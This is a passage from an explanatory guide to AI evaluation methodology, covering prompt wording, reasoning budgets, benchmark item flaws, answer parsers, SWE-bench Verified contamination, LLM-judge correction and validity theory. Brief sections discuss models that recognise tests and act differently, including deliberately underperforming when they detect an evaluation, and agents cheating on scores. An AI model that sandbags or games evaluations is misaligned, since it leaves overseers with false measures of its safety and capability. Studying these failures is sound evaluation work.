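There is less evidence on the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on groups of four closely related, easy prompts. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on all 16 attempts at a group (four per prompt) only 85.8% of the time. A system that failed at random on 3% of attempts would pass all 16 just 61% of the time, so the failures must cluster on particular prompts.

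Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that earlier models had failed, and some of their variants change the correct answer as well as the wording. Their results confirm that the newest models still make systematic errors, but don't show how many of those errors come from wording alone.

### Three ways to treat a condition

An evaluator can fix a condition, sample over it or model it.

| Treatment | What the evaluator does | What the result supports |
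|---|---|---|
| Fix it | Uses one value throughout | A claim about the system under that condition |
| Sample over it | Tests many values and averages the scores | A claim about average performance over the range sampled |
| Model it | Tests several levels and estimates how the score changes between them | A claim about how much the condition matters, and predictions within the tested range |

Fixing a condition takes fewer runs and makes a test easy to repeat, but a prompt that suits one system may lower another's performance. Sampling needs more runs and a reason to think the sample resembles real use. Modelling needs enough data at each level of the condition and an assumption about how the condition affects performance. Evaluators can also combine these treatments. Jo and Wilson, for example, averaged over wording but fixed the sampling settings and context, so their results don't cover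 questions asked in the middle of a long conversation.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for treating the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated runs and varied conditions a basic requirement. That makes sense for claims about dependable performance, but varying the conditions would add cost without strengthening a narrow claim about one fixed setup.

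How an evaluation should handle a condition such as wording or computing budget depends largely on who controls it in real use. Users vary their wording without thinking about it, which is a reason to test a sample of wordings. They choose and pay for a computing budget, so they benefit from knowing what performance to expect at each budget.

#### Tools and agent software

A calculator or other tool can change which skill a problem requires, so an average of scores with and without it would not be a clear measure of either skill. Evaluators should usually keep the available tools constant within each test and report a separate result for each set of tools.

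An AI agent's performance also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its tools and returns the results. A score from one scaffold therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models with one scaffold for each of two benchmarks, and warns that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. To make a claim about the model alone, an evaluator would need to test it with several scaffolds.

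Rabanser and colleagues varied how the tools behaved by introducing faults and changing data formats. Most models coped well with both. Models differed more in how well they coped with reworded instructions, and the newest ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were generally only modestly better at this than older ones.

#### Number of attempts

The number of attempts is easy to model once the evaluator has estimated A, a system's chance of solving a given problem on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, then

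chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

chance of success on all k attempts = Aᵏ

The evaluator calculates these values for each problem and then averages them over the test. Calculating them from the system's overall average would give the wrong answer, because successes can be spread differently across problems in systems with the same average.

Faghih and colleagues found such a case on a benchmark of tool use. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen-3 1.7B, a much smaller model, had nearly the same average success rate. When each request was worded five ways, GPT-5.4 mini was 9.6 points ahead if all five had to succeed and 6.8 points behind if one success was enough. A programmer who can check each answer and try again might prefer the smaller model, while someone who can't check them should prefer GPT-5.4 mini.

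Results also depend on whether the attempts use the same wording. In the test of four models, using five wordings once each, rather than one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Evaluators who repeat one prompt therefore tend to underestimate what a system can sometimes do and overestimate how dependable it is.

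#### Reasoning budget

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. Evaluators measure the length of this reasoning in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 on the front-and-behind questions at four levels of reasoning effort. They also reworded the statements, for example by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy".

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 names, original | 4 to 1,024 names, reworded | 2,048 names, original | 2,048 names, reworded |
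|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

On lists of up to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 failed nearly a quarter of these questions at one effort setting and almost none at another. More reasoning also made the model less sensitive to wording. Without reasoning, its answers to the two versions were both right or both wrong in 79.2% of pairs, compared with 99.4% at high effort.

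With 2,048 names, however, the two wordings still differed by 29 points at high effort. Jiang and Zhai presented these longer lists differently, so length may not be the only cause. Either way, an evaluator who had tested only the shorter lists would have wrongly concluded that enough reasoning removes the effect of wording.

A model can also run out of budget before it finishes an answer. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was correct on every original question it finished, but counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered its accuracy to 87.0%. An evaluator should report both figures, because the first describes the quality of completed answers and the second describes what a user gets under that limit.

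More reasoning can lower a model's score, so evaluators have to test several computing budgets. When Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

### Can response time show how hard a system worked?

Some human tests record response times, because a slow answer can indicate effort or a lack of fluency. An AI system's response time depends heavily on the hardware, the network and how many other requests the server is handling. The same answer could take two seconds on an idle server and ten on a busy one, with no difference in the reasoning.

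Jo and Wilson suggest modelling the amount of computation instead:

log Tᵢⱼ = τᵢ + λᵢζⱼ + βZᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the computation that system j spends on question i, such as its number of reasoning tokens. τᵢ (tau) is how much deliberation the question tends to produce, and ζⱼ (zeta) is the system's general tendency to deliberate. λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly that tendency affects the computation spent on this question. Zᵢⱼ stands for technical conditions such as server load, and β is their weight. These conditions matter most when T is measured in seconds.

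Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects multiply. If a question's λ is 0.7, a system whose tendency to deliberate is one unit higher spends about twice as much computation on that question. With enough data, the model could separate questions that call for long reasoning from systems that reason at length about everything. Jo and Wilson propose the equation but do not fit it to data.

Token counts don't measure ability or difficulty. On the 2,048-name lists at low effort, GPT-5.4 averaged 3,623 tokens on the original version and 910 on the reworded one, which it answered less accurately.

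### What if a system recognises the test?

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use under matching conditions. That assumption fails if the system can recognise a test and responds differently to it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training can produce one kind of behaviour on exam-like text and another on ordinary requests. The context effect in the expanded equation is then g(test) during the evaluation and g(use) afterwards, and the evaluator observes only g(test).

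This error can go in either direction. A system that is more careful during tests will look safer than it is, and a system that performs dangerous skills worse during tests than outside them will look less capable than it is. Adding questions, phrasings and attempts doesn't solve the problem, because they are part of the same test and the same shift affects them.

Evaluators can reduce the difference between tests and real use by building items from records of real requests, and they can compare test results with results in use. If scores change as a test becomes more realistic, one possible cause is that the model recognizes less realistic versions as tests. Realistic tasks may also be harder, so the change alone doesn't prove that recognition is the cause.

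### Conditions for the invented evaluation

The evaluator of word problems makes the following decisions. All the details are invented.

| Condition | Treatment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sample over it | Several people each write a version of every problem. |
| Tools | Fix it | The system gets no calculator, code or hints. |
| Instructions and sampling settings | Fix it | Every system gets the same short instruction and runs at its provider's default settings. |
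| Attempts | Model it | The system makes one attempt at each version. The evaluator uses the success rates to estimate results for other numbers of attempts. |
| Reasoning budget | Fix it, then model it | The main test has one token limit for all systems. Further runs use half and double that limit. Unfinished answers count as failures, and the evaluator also reports them separately. |

All versions of a problem keep the same numbers and steps, and roughly the same length. Length matters because, under a rival theory, long texts cause the failures. If one version had two extra sentences, its length would change along with its wording, and either could explain a failure.

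The predictions of 83%, 50% and 17% apply only to the main test's token limit. If doubling the limit moved the point of 50% success from six steps to seven and left the slope unchanged, success on six-step problems would rise from 50% to 69%. The evaluator would then report the chain length the system can handle at each limit.

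## Do the items and the scoring support the inference?

The evaluator's predictions assume that a word problem labelled "six steps" takes six steps and that every answer is scored correctly. Either assumption can be wrong without a noticeable change in the average score.

Items fail in two ways. They can leave out part of the capability, which testing specialists call *construct underrepresentation*. If every word problem began with a multiplication and ended with a subtraction, a system could do well without using the result of a division in a later step. Items can also require something other than the capability, which introduces *construct-irrelevant variance*. A problem about how many pencils Ana uses in a fortnight also tests whether the system knows that a fortnight is 14 days. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the target phenomenon "and only the phenomenon".

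Removing distractions from the items can narrow what they test. An evaluator who cuts every unusual word and situation may be left with fifty near-copies of one problem.

### Designing a benchmark around evidence

In 2003, the education researcher Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out a way of designing exams around the evidence that each part provides about a student. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapt it to language models under the name evidence-centred benchmark design. The designer starts with the intended use, which means deciding what systems to test, who will read the results and how they should interpret them. Five modules follow:

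- The *capability module* defines what the benchmark should measure and connects it to the intended use.
- The *content module* is the pool of available items, which should draw out evidence about the capability.
- The *adaptation module* covers how systems receive the items, including the prompt and any worked examples. It should not put some systems at a disadvantage.
- The *assembly module* is the rule for choosing items from the pool, so that there is enough evidence about every capability.
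- The *evidence module* turns each response into a score and then combines the scores.

For each module, the designer has to describe the choice, justify it and support the justification. For example, the evaluator describes one choice by writing down the rule that every number in the word problems stays below 100. The justification is that systems rarely make mistakes with small numbers, so most failures will come from the chain of steps. This is a hypothesis, and near-perfect results on one-step problems with the same numbers would support it. If systems got one in ten of those problems wrong, the evaluator would have to drop the justification, even if they had documented it carefully.

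Liu and colleagues turned the modules into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of real users' yes-or-no questions, SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets into a test of language understanding, and HELM is a much broader suite that began with 15 existing datasets. The papers that introduced these benchmarks describe many design choices but justify few of them and rarely offer support.

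HELM, for example, reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ was not designed for that, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that it would work. HELM also capped each dataset at 1,000 items without describing how they were picked. When the creators of the three benchmarks justified their metrics, they often said only that the metrics were standard or followed earlier work.

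Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed evidence on websites or in code. They admit that collecting supporting evidence is expensive and that designers might fill in the worksheet as a formality. They leave to future work whether the framework helps people build better benchmarks.

### How to check the items

For the content and assembly modules, the evaluator needs to find the bad items before they affect a conclusion. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

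1. **Sample from a defined space of tasks.** For the word problems, the evaluator can list the allowed chain lengths and orders of operations, then draw problems at random from each combination. A random sample supports a claim about the whole space. A collection of whatever problems were easy to find supports a claim about those problems.

2. **Have experts solve the items without seeing the answer key.** If two competent solvers agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the question may be ambiguous. Solvers should also write down their steps, because a problem can be easier than its label. If Ana doubles her pencils and then gives half of them away, she is back where she started, and a solver can skip two of the steps.

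3. **Test the sub-skills separately.** A system that understands each sentence and does each calculation correctly, but fails the full problem, is probably failing at the links. It also helps to run a trivial program that always gives the last number in the text. Any problem it solves needs a closer look.

4. **Look for contamination**, meaning that a system met the items or their answers during training. The evaluator can write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores drop, or try to get the system to recite the old ones.

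5. **Inspect the items that strong systems fail and weak systems pass.** These are the most likely to have a wrong key or a misleading question.

Problems written by experts still need the second step. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's three easier tiers and 40% of those in the hardest. Epoch AI therefore rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. In the easier tiers, a raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%. The rescaling assumes that no system gets credit for a faulty problem.

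*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 language-model benchmarks and finds that nearly half are saturated, meaning that their scores no longer separate models well. Expert curation seemed to help benchmarks resist saturation, while making the test data public had no effect. This result doesn't show that contamination is harmless, since a benchmark can saturate simply because models have improved, and a contaminated score can mislead people long before it gets near 100%.

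### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, so having experts check them all would be very expensive. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers to decide which questions the experts should read.

Their argument starts from the common practice of reporting an average score, which fully captures a system's ability only if the Rasch model holds. Under that model, a more able system has a better chance of success on each item. Across a group of systems, success on one item should therefore go with success on any other, and a negative correlation between two items suggests that the model may not hold.

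Suppose 100 systems try two problems, with 60 solving one and 65 solving the other. If the results were unrelated, about 39 systems would solve both. If ability helps with both problems, the number should be higher. A count of 30 would mean that success on one problem goes with failure on the other, which a single shared ability can't explain. (The numbers are invented.)

Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each item:

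- The average *tetrachoric correlation* with the other items. This estimates how strongly two underlying continuous abilities are related when only right and wrong answers are visible.
- The *scalability coefficient*, which compares the item's links to the other items with what chance would produce.
- The *item-total correlation*, which is the correlation between success on the item and the total score.

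They first tried the method on 997 questions from GSM8K, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. All three statistics found bad questions faster than two simpler methods, one of which just measures how much the models' answers vary. But each statistic missed some bad questions, and the three flagged different ones.

Truong and colleagues then used tetrachoric correlations on nine benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, general knowledge, Thai school and professional exams, and AI safety. Each had results from 40 to 91 models. Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. They confirmed serious flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%) on the benchmark where the method worked best, and in fewer on the others. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions remained among those nobody read.

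Some of the faults would be hard to guess from a score. In the Thai exam, scanning software had apparently turned a seven into a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. One safety question was a request for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about birds scored better because their stories didn't stereotype anyone.

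The method needs many varied systems. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models with similar training make similar mistakes. To avoid this problem, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlate below 0.8 with one another, which left 114 models for an audit of 20,986 items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods suit.

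### Items that measure more than one thing

Truong and colleagues look for items that don't fit a single ability. *BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2026, allows for several abilities from the start. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each question a separate discrimination for each ability.

Ai2 fitted the model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten come from Ai2's own suite of safety tests. The fitting procedure didn't use these categories. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Ai2 found the same two each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

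Most benchmarks matched their labels, with some exceptions. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety tests, depended much more on general reasoning. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of the two people and notice what the text does and doesn't establish, so a low score may partly reflect poor reading.

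WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. Ai2 scores a model highly if it refuses or lacks the knowledge to answer, so models that reason better got lower scores, and an ignorant model could look safe. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on its ordinary harmful requests tracked the safety dimension, but scores on its requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, tracked it much less closely.

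The names of the dimensions come from people looking at which questions belong to each, not from the statistical analysis. The direction of each dimension is also arbitrary. In one of Ai2's charts, a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model. Combining six reasoning tests with ten safety tests is likely to produce dimensions that look like reasoning and safety, and questions can also correlate merely because they share a scoring format. Repeating the analysis shows that the estimates are stable, but a different selection of benchmarks might well give different dimensions.

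*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate audit of HarmBench, concludes more cautiously that a single dimension is too weak to explain the answers, but that its analysis can't identify what the extra dimensions represent. BenchMIRT probably warrants the same caution, at least until someone tests its labels on new questions. Safety items raise a further concern because, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, models may deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, and an item response model would treat that behaviour as a trait like any other.

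### Why not delete every flagged item?

Automatically deleting every item with a negative correlation would save a lot of work but would also remove good items. Even on the benchmark where Truong and colleagues had their best result, experts did not confirm a serious flaw in 8 of the 50 flagged questions. Some sound items will be flagged by chance. With 40 unrelated systems, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so a sound item with a true correlation of 0.1 would show a negative correlation roughly a quarter of the time.

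A flagged item may also be the only one that tests a neglected part of the capability. If 95 word problems involve multiplication and five involve division, and some otherwise strong systems are bad at division, those five may correlate poorly with the total. Deleting them would make the statistics look better but narrow the test. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that items depending on different skills can have negative correlations even when nothing is wrong with the items.

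Deletion is also circular. If the evaluator removes everything that contradicts the Rasch model, the model will fit what remains, so the good fit will not be evidence for the theory.

By reading the item, an evaluator can usually find a better remedy than discarding it. Suppose Ana has 24 pencils, gives half to Ben and a third to Cara, and the question is how many she has left. The answer is 4 if Cara gets a third of the original 24, and 8 if she gets a third of what remained after Ben's share. Both readings are reasonable, but the second adds a step that depends on an earlier result. The evaluator can keep the problem and reword the ambiguous sentence. If the fault is in the answer key or the scoring, the evaluator should correct the key or rescore the existing answers.

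Unflagged items still need some checking. If an item's answer key is wrong and every system fails it as a result, the scores don't vary, so correlations can't reveal the error.

### When the scoring program is wrong

Many benchmarks rely on an *answer parser*, a program that extracts the final answer from a model's text and compares it with the answer key. In the GSM8K results that Truong and colleagues examined, the parser took the last number in the response. It didn't accept "15.0" for "15", or "3 PM" for "15:00". One question gave prices in the form $0.25 and asked for a total, and the parser marked "$7.00" wrong but "$7" correct.

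These faults were common. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 questions, and people then checked them. About 30 were invalid: roughly 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The model's review had 98% precision. Faulty items of any kind can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after reviewers revised the questions.

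A parser is easy to test. The evaluator writes correct answers in every format a system might use, adds some wrong answers, and checks that the parser marks each one correctly.

#### Unit tests and SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks usually score a solution with *unit tests*, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests, and its solution must pass every test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers on each task.

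In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks |
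|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the task description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a task with wide tests, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

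The 59.4% applies to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so it overstates the share of faulty tasks in the whole set. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement.

A model with prior knowledge of the answers could still score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

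OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, with instructions to elicit anything they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

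The recitations prove that some tasks were in the models' training data, but they don't show how many points this added to the scores. The impossible tasks are better evidence of that effect, since the most obvious explanation for a pass is that the answer was in the training data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

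### Scoring agents by what they leave behind

An agent may take hundreds of actions, and there is often no single answer to check against an answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab, which studies AI measurement, points out that the "item" is then a whole episode, and that scoring may require resetting the environment and verifying its state.

A common method is a *final-state check*, in which a program compares the final state of a database, website or set of files with the state a successful agent would leave. Suppose the task is to cancel a customer's duplicate order. A check that covers only that order will pass an agent that cancelled every order in the shop. If the right response is to refuse the request and change nothing, a final-state check will pass an agent that crashed on startup. A stricter check that requires one exact final state will fail an agent that solved the problem acceptably but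 left a different state.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the inference into two parts. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target capability. A task lacks this validity if, for example, an agent can succeed by finding the answer in a forgotten file. *Outcome validity* means that the agent gets a positive result if and only if it succeeded at the task, which isn't the case when an agent crashes and still passes. Zhu and colleagues drew on a study of popular benchmarks, software testing practices and their own experience to build the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has a part for each kind of validity and a third for reporting.

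*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows the checklist in use. Its agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, and cheating on the score is an obvious risk. Pilot runs exposed several shortcuts, which the researchers closed. They built each task from a reproduction that people had verified and kept the agent away from the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with standard code, and another reads each record for signs of cheating. The researchers had validated this second agent against human judgement. The main limitation they acknowledge is that they didn't compare the agents with human researchers.

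An evaluator can also catch many faults by running an agent that does nothing and one that follows a known correct solution. The do-nothing agent should fail every task that requires action, and the correct solution should always pass.

### Correcting for the errors of an LLM judge

Free-form answers such as essays and explanations are hard to mark with an ordinary program, so evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs. Benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench test these judges, but a good result on them does not establish how often a judge will err on a new task, and their labels can also be wrong or subjective. Evaluators therefore need to have people mark a sample of the answers from their own evaluation.

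Two numbers describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is p, the judge will pass

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the correct answers that it passes, and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for p gives

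p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

In a pilot of the invented evaluation, systems phrase their answers in many ways, so the evaluator tries a judge. It passes 60% of the answers. Human marking gives it a sensitivity of 0.95 but a specificity of only 0.70, because the judge tends to accept convincing working that leads to a wrong number. The corrected rate is

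(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are correct and the judge passes 438 of them. It also passes 162 of the 538 wrong ones, which makes 600 passes. (All these numbers are invented.)

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. With 1,000 independent answers, the observed 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the evaluator estimated sensitivity from 100 correct answers and specificity from 100 wrong ones, the corrected 46% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 55%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so marking more wrong answers by hand would reduce it more than running the systems on more problems.

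#### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the answers that people marked. This can easily be false when the evaluator compares systems. A judge might accept more wrong answers when they are fluent or written in a style like its own. Suppose two systems both have an observed rate of 60%, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 for one and 0.85 for the other. The corrected rates are 46% and 56%. If the evaluator pooled the human marks to get a single specificity, both systems would get the same corrected rate.

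The safest response is to validate the judge separately for each system. People mark a random sample of the answers the judge passed and another of those it failed. If 73% of the passed answers and 6% of the failed ones are actually correct, the true rate is about 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.06, or 46% again. This method needs no error rates from other systems, but it requires human marking for each system.

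Error rates can also change with the type of problem. A judge that is reliable on short answers may miss mistakes in long ones, and then a single correction for the whole test will be too large for some problems and too small for others.

Disagreement between human graders is harder to fix, because sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's agreement with those graders. Suppose a system is right 20% of the time, and the human graders mark 10% of answers wrongly, at random, so they pass 26%. Measured against their marks, a perfect judge has a sensitivity of about 0.69 and a specificity of about 0.97, and the formula changes its accurate 20% to 26%. A second opinion will help if graders disagree because they make careless mistakes. But if they disagree about what counts as a good answer, there is no single true pass rate to recover, and the evaluator has to go back to the definition of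 success.

The correction becomes useless when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It can even give a negative pass rate. With a specificity of 0.70, an observed rate of 25% would do so, because the judge should pass about 30% of answers even if all of them are wrong. When the result is far below zero, the likeliest explanation is that the error rates came from answers unlike the ones in the test. (How results change with the judge's prompt and settings is a matter for the final report.)

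### Items and scoring in the invented evaluation

A lenient judge would do more harm on the word problems than inflating the average, even if the theory were exactly right and the judge had the same error rates at every chain length.

| Dependent steps | True success rate | Share the judge would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 63% |
| 8 | 17% | 41% |

The judge barely affects the results for short chains, where there are few wrong answers to let through. At eight steps, it more than doubles the measured success rate, from the 17% the theory predicts to 41%. The evaluator might then reject a correct theory because of bad marking.

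The answers in this test are whole numbers, so the evaluator decides not to depend on the judge. The evaluator now instructs each system to put its final answer on a separate line, which a parser reads. Before the test, the evaluator tries the parser on answers such as "5", "5.0", "five" and "5 pencils each". The judge scores only the answers that the parser can't read, and a person checks every verdict.

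Two people also solve every problem without the answer key and write down their steps. If either finds a shortcut, the evaluator rewrites the problem or changes its label. The evaluator writes new stories and numbers and keeps them private until the test is over, so a system can't have memorized the answers, though it may still have been trained on thousands of similar problems. If weaker systems solve a problem more often than stronger ones, the two solvers review it, and the evaluator keeps it unless they can identify a flaw.

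## How can the theory be tested and rejected?

The evaluator of the word problems now has written predictions, checked items and a working parser. To find out whether the theory is right, the evaluator next has to know what would count as success. High scores would not be enough, because a system can score well for reasons unrelated to the theory. Specialists have argued for seventy years about what makes a test a valid measure, and three accounts dominate the debate.

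### Three accounts of validity

The oldest comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). On their view, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of predicted relations that connects it to other constructs and to observations. A network for reasoning might include the predictions that good reasoners also have good working memory and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores match these predictions.

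The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In their argument-based account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores rather than to the test itself. An interpretation or use is valid if someone can state the assumptions that lead from score to conclusion and support each with evidence. A score on the word problems might justify ranking two systems without justifying the use of either as a tutor.

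*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a simpler, causal definition, under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury, regardless of whether the readings also correlate with ice cream sales.

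### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues for the network account. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside a language model and to produce its answers, and it is unclear what that would mean beyond the model behaving as we expect reasoners to behave. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found parts that handle Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that benchmarks can't measure capabilities, since words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do whether or not they name anything inside.

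The argument-based account avoids this problem, but Freiesleben thinks it offers little help in working out what the construct is. Kane largely conceded that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Networks are also easier to test on AI than on people, because running a model on one more benchmark is fairly cheap, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests.

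Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection to networks that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if a capability does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. This condition is easy to meet among language models, because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any network of positive correlations will seem to fit the data. Defenders of the causal account can add that an evaluator can collect causal evidence without locating reasoning inside a model. Changing only one feature of a problem shows whether that feature causes failures. Such an experiment can rule out explanations that correlations leave open, though it doesn't prove that an inner ability exists.

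Comparisons between systems are also limited because a pattern across individuals doesn't establish what happens within any one of them, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. If models with better working memory also handle longer chains, that doesn't show that any single model uses its memory to link the steps.

The best reply from the argument-based side is that its account can include the network account. The evaluator defends the network as one of the argument's assumptions, then addresses the question of use, which a network can't settle. Freiesleben seems to accept much of this, since *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adopts the argument-based account and treats it as compatible with a causal one. This is the sensible position for an evaluator, because the network supplies predictions to test and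 the argument limits the conclusion to what the tests support.

The hard part is getting a network. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning, and groups those abilities under one general factor. The theory has decades of evidence behind it and keeps "reasoning" close to what people mean by the word, but it was developed for people and may not fit language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, Ilić and Gignac sorted the tasks on a public leaderboard by abilities from this theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 language models. Psychology also offers few examples to follow. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's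 advice to quantify validity with networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The steps from a score to a construct

Freiesleben and Zezulka break the inference from a benchmark score into steps, each with its own conditions. The table applies four of them to the word problems.

| Step | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would score about the same on new problems of this kind. | The problems are independent of the system's training, fairly sampled and numerous enough. |
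| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of multi-step arithmetic. | Results hold up across related tests, and one way of scoring is informative about others. |
| Conceptualization | The score describes multi-step arithmetic in general. | The problems capture the essentials of the task and its main varieties, and the scoring reflects success. |
| Theorization | The system has a certain ability to link dependent steps. | A plausible theory explains this ability and its relation to others, and the test samples the behaviour that the theory connects to it. |

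Kane compared such steps to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When another team rebuilt it with new images, models did about 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. An ImageNet error rate therefore doesn't carry over to other images, though a model that ranks higher on ImageNet usually ranks higher elsewhere too. Freiesleben and Zezulka would narrow the conclusion to rankings and then check that narrower conclusion from the start.

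Developing a theory of the capability is the most demanding step in evaluating language models. Nobody knows how far the processes inside them resemble human thinking, so a theory borrowed from psychology needs testing before an evaluation can rely on it. The influence of irrelevant skills is also hard to detect, because they can raise scores as well as lower them.

### Tests that the theory could fail

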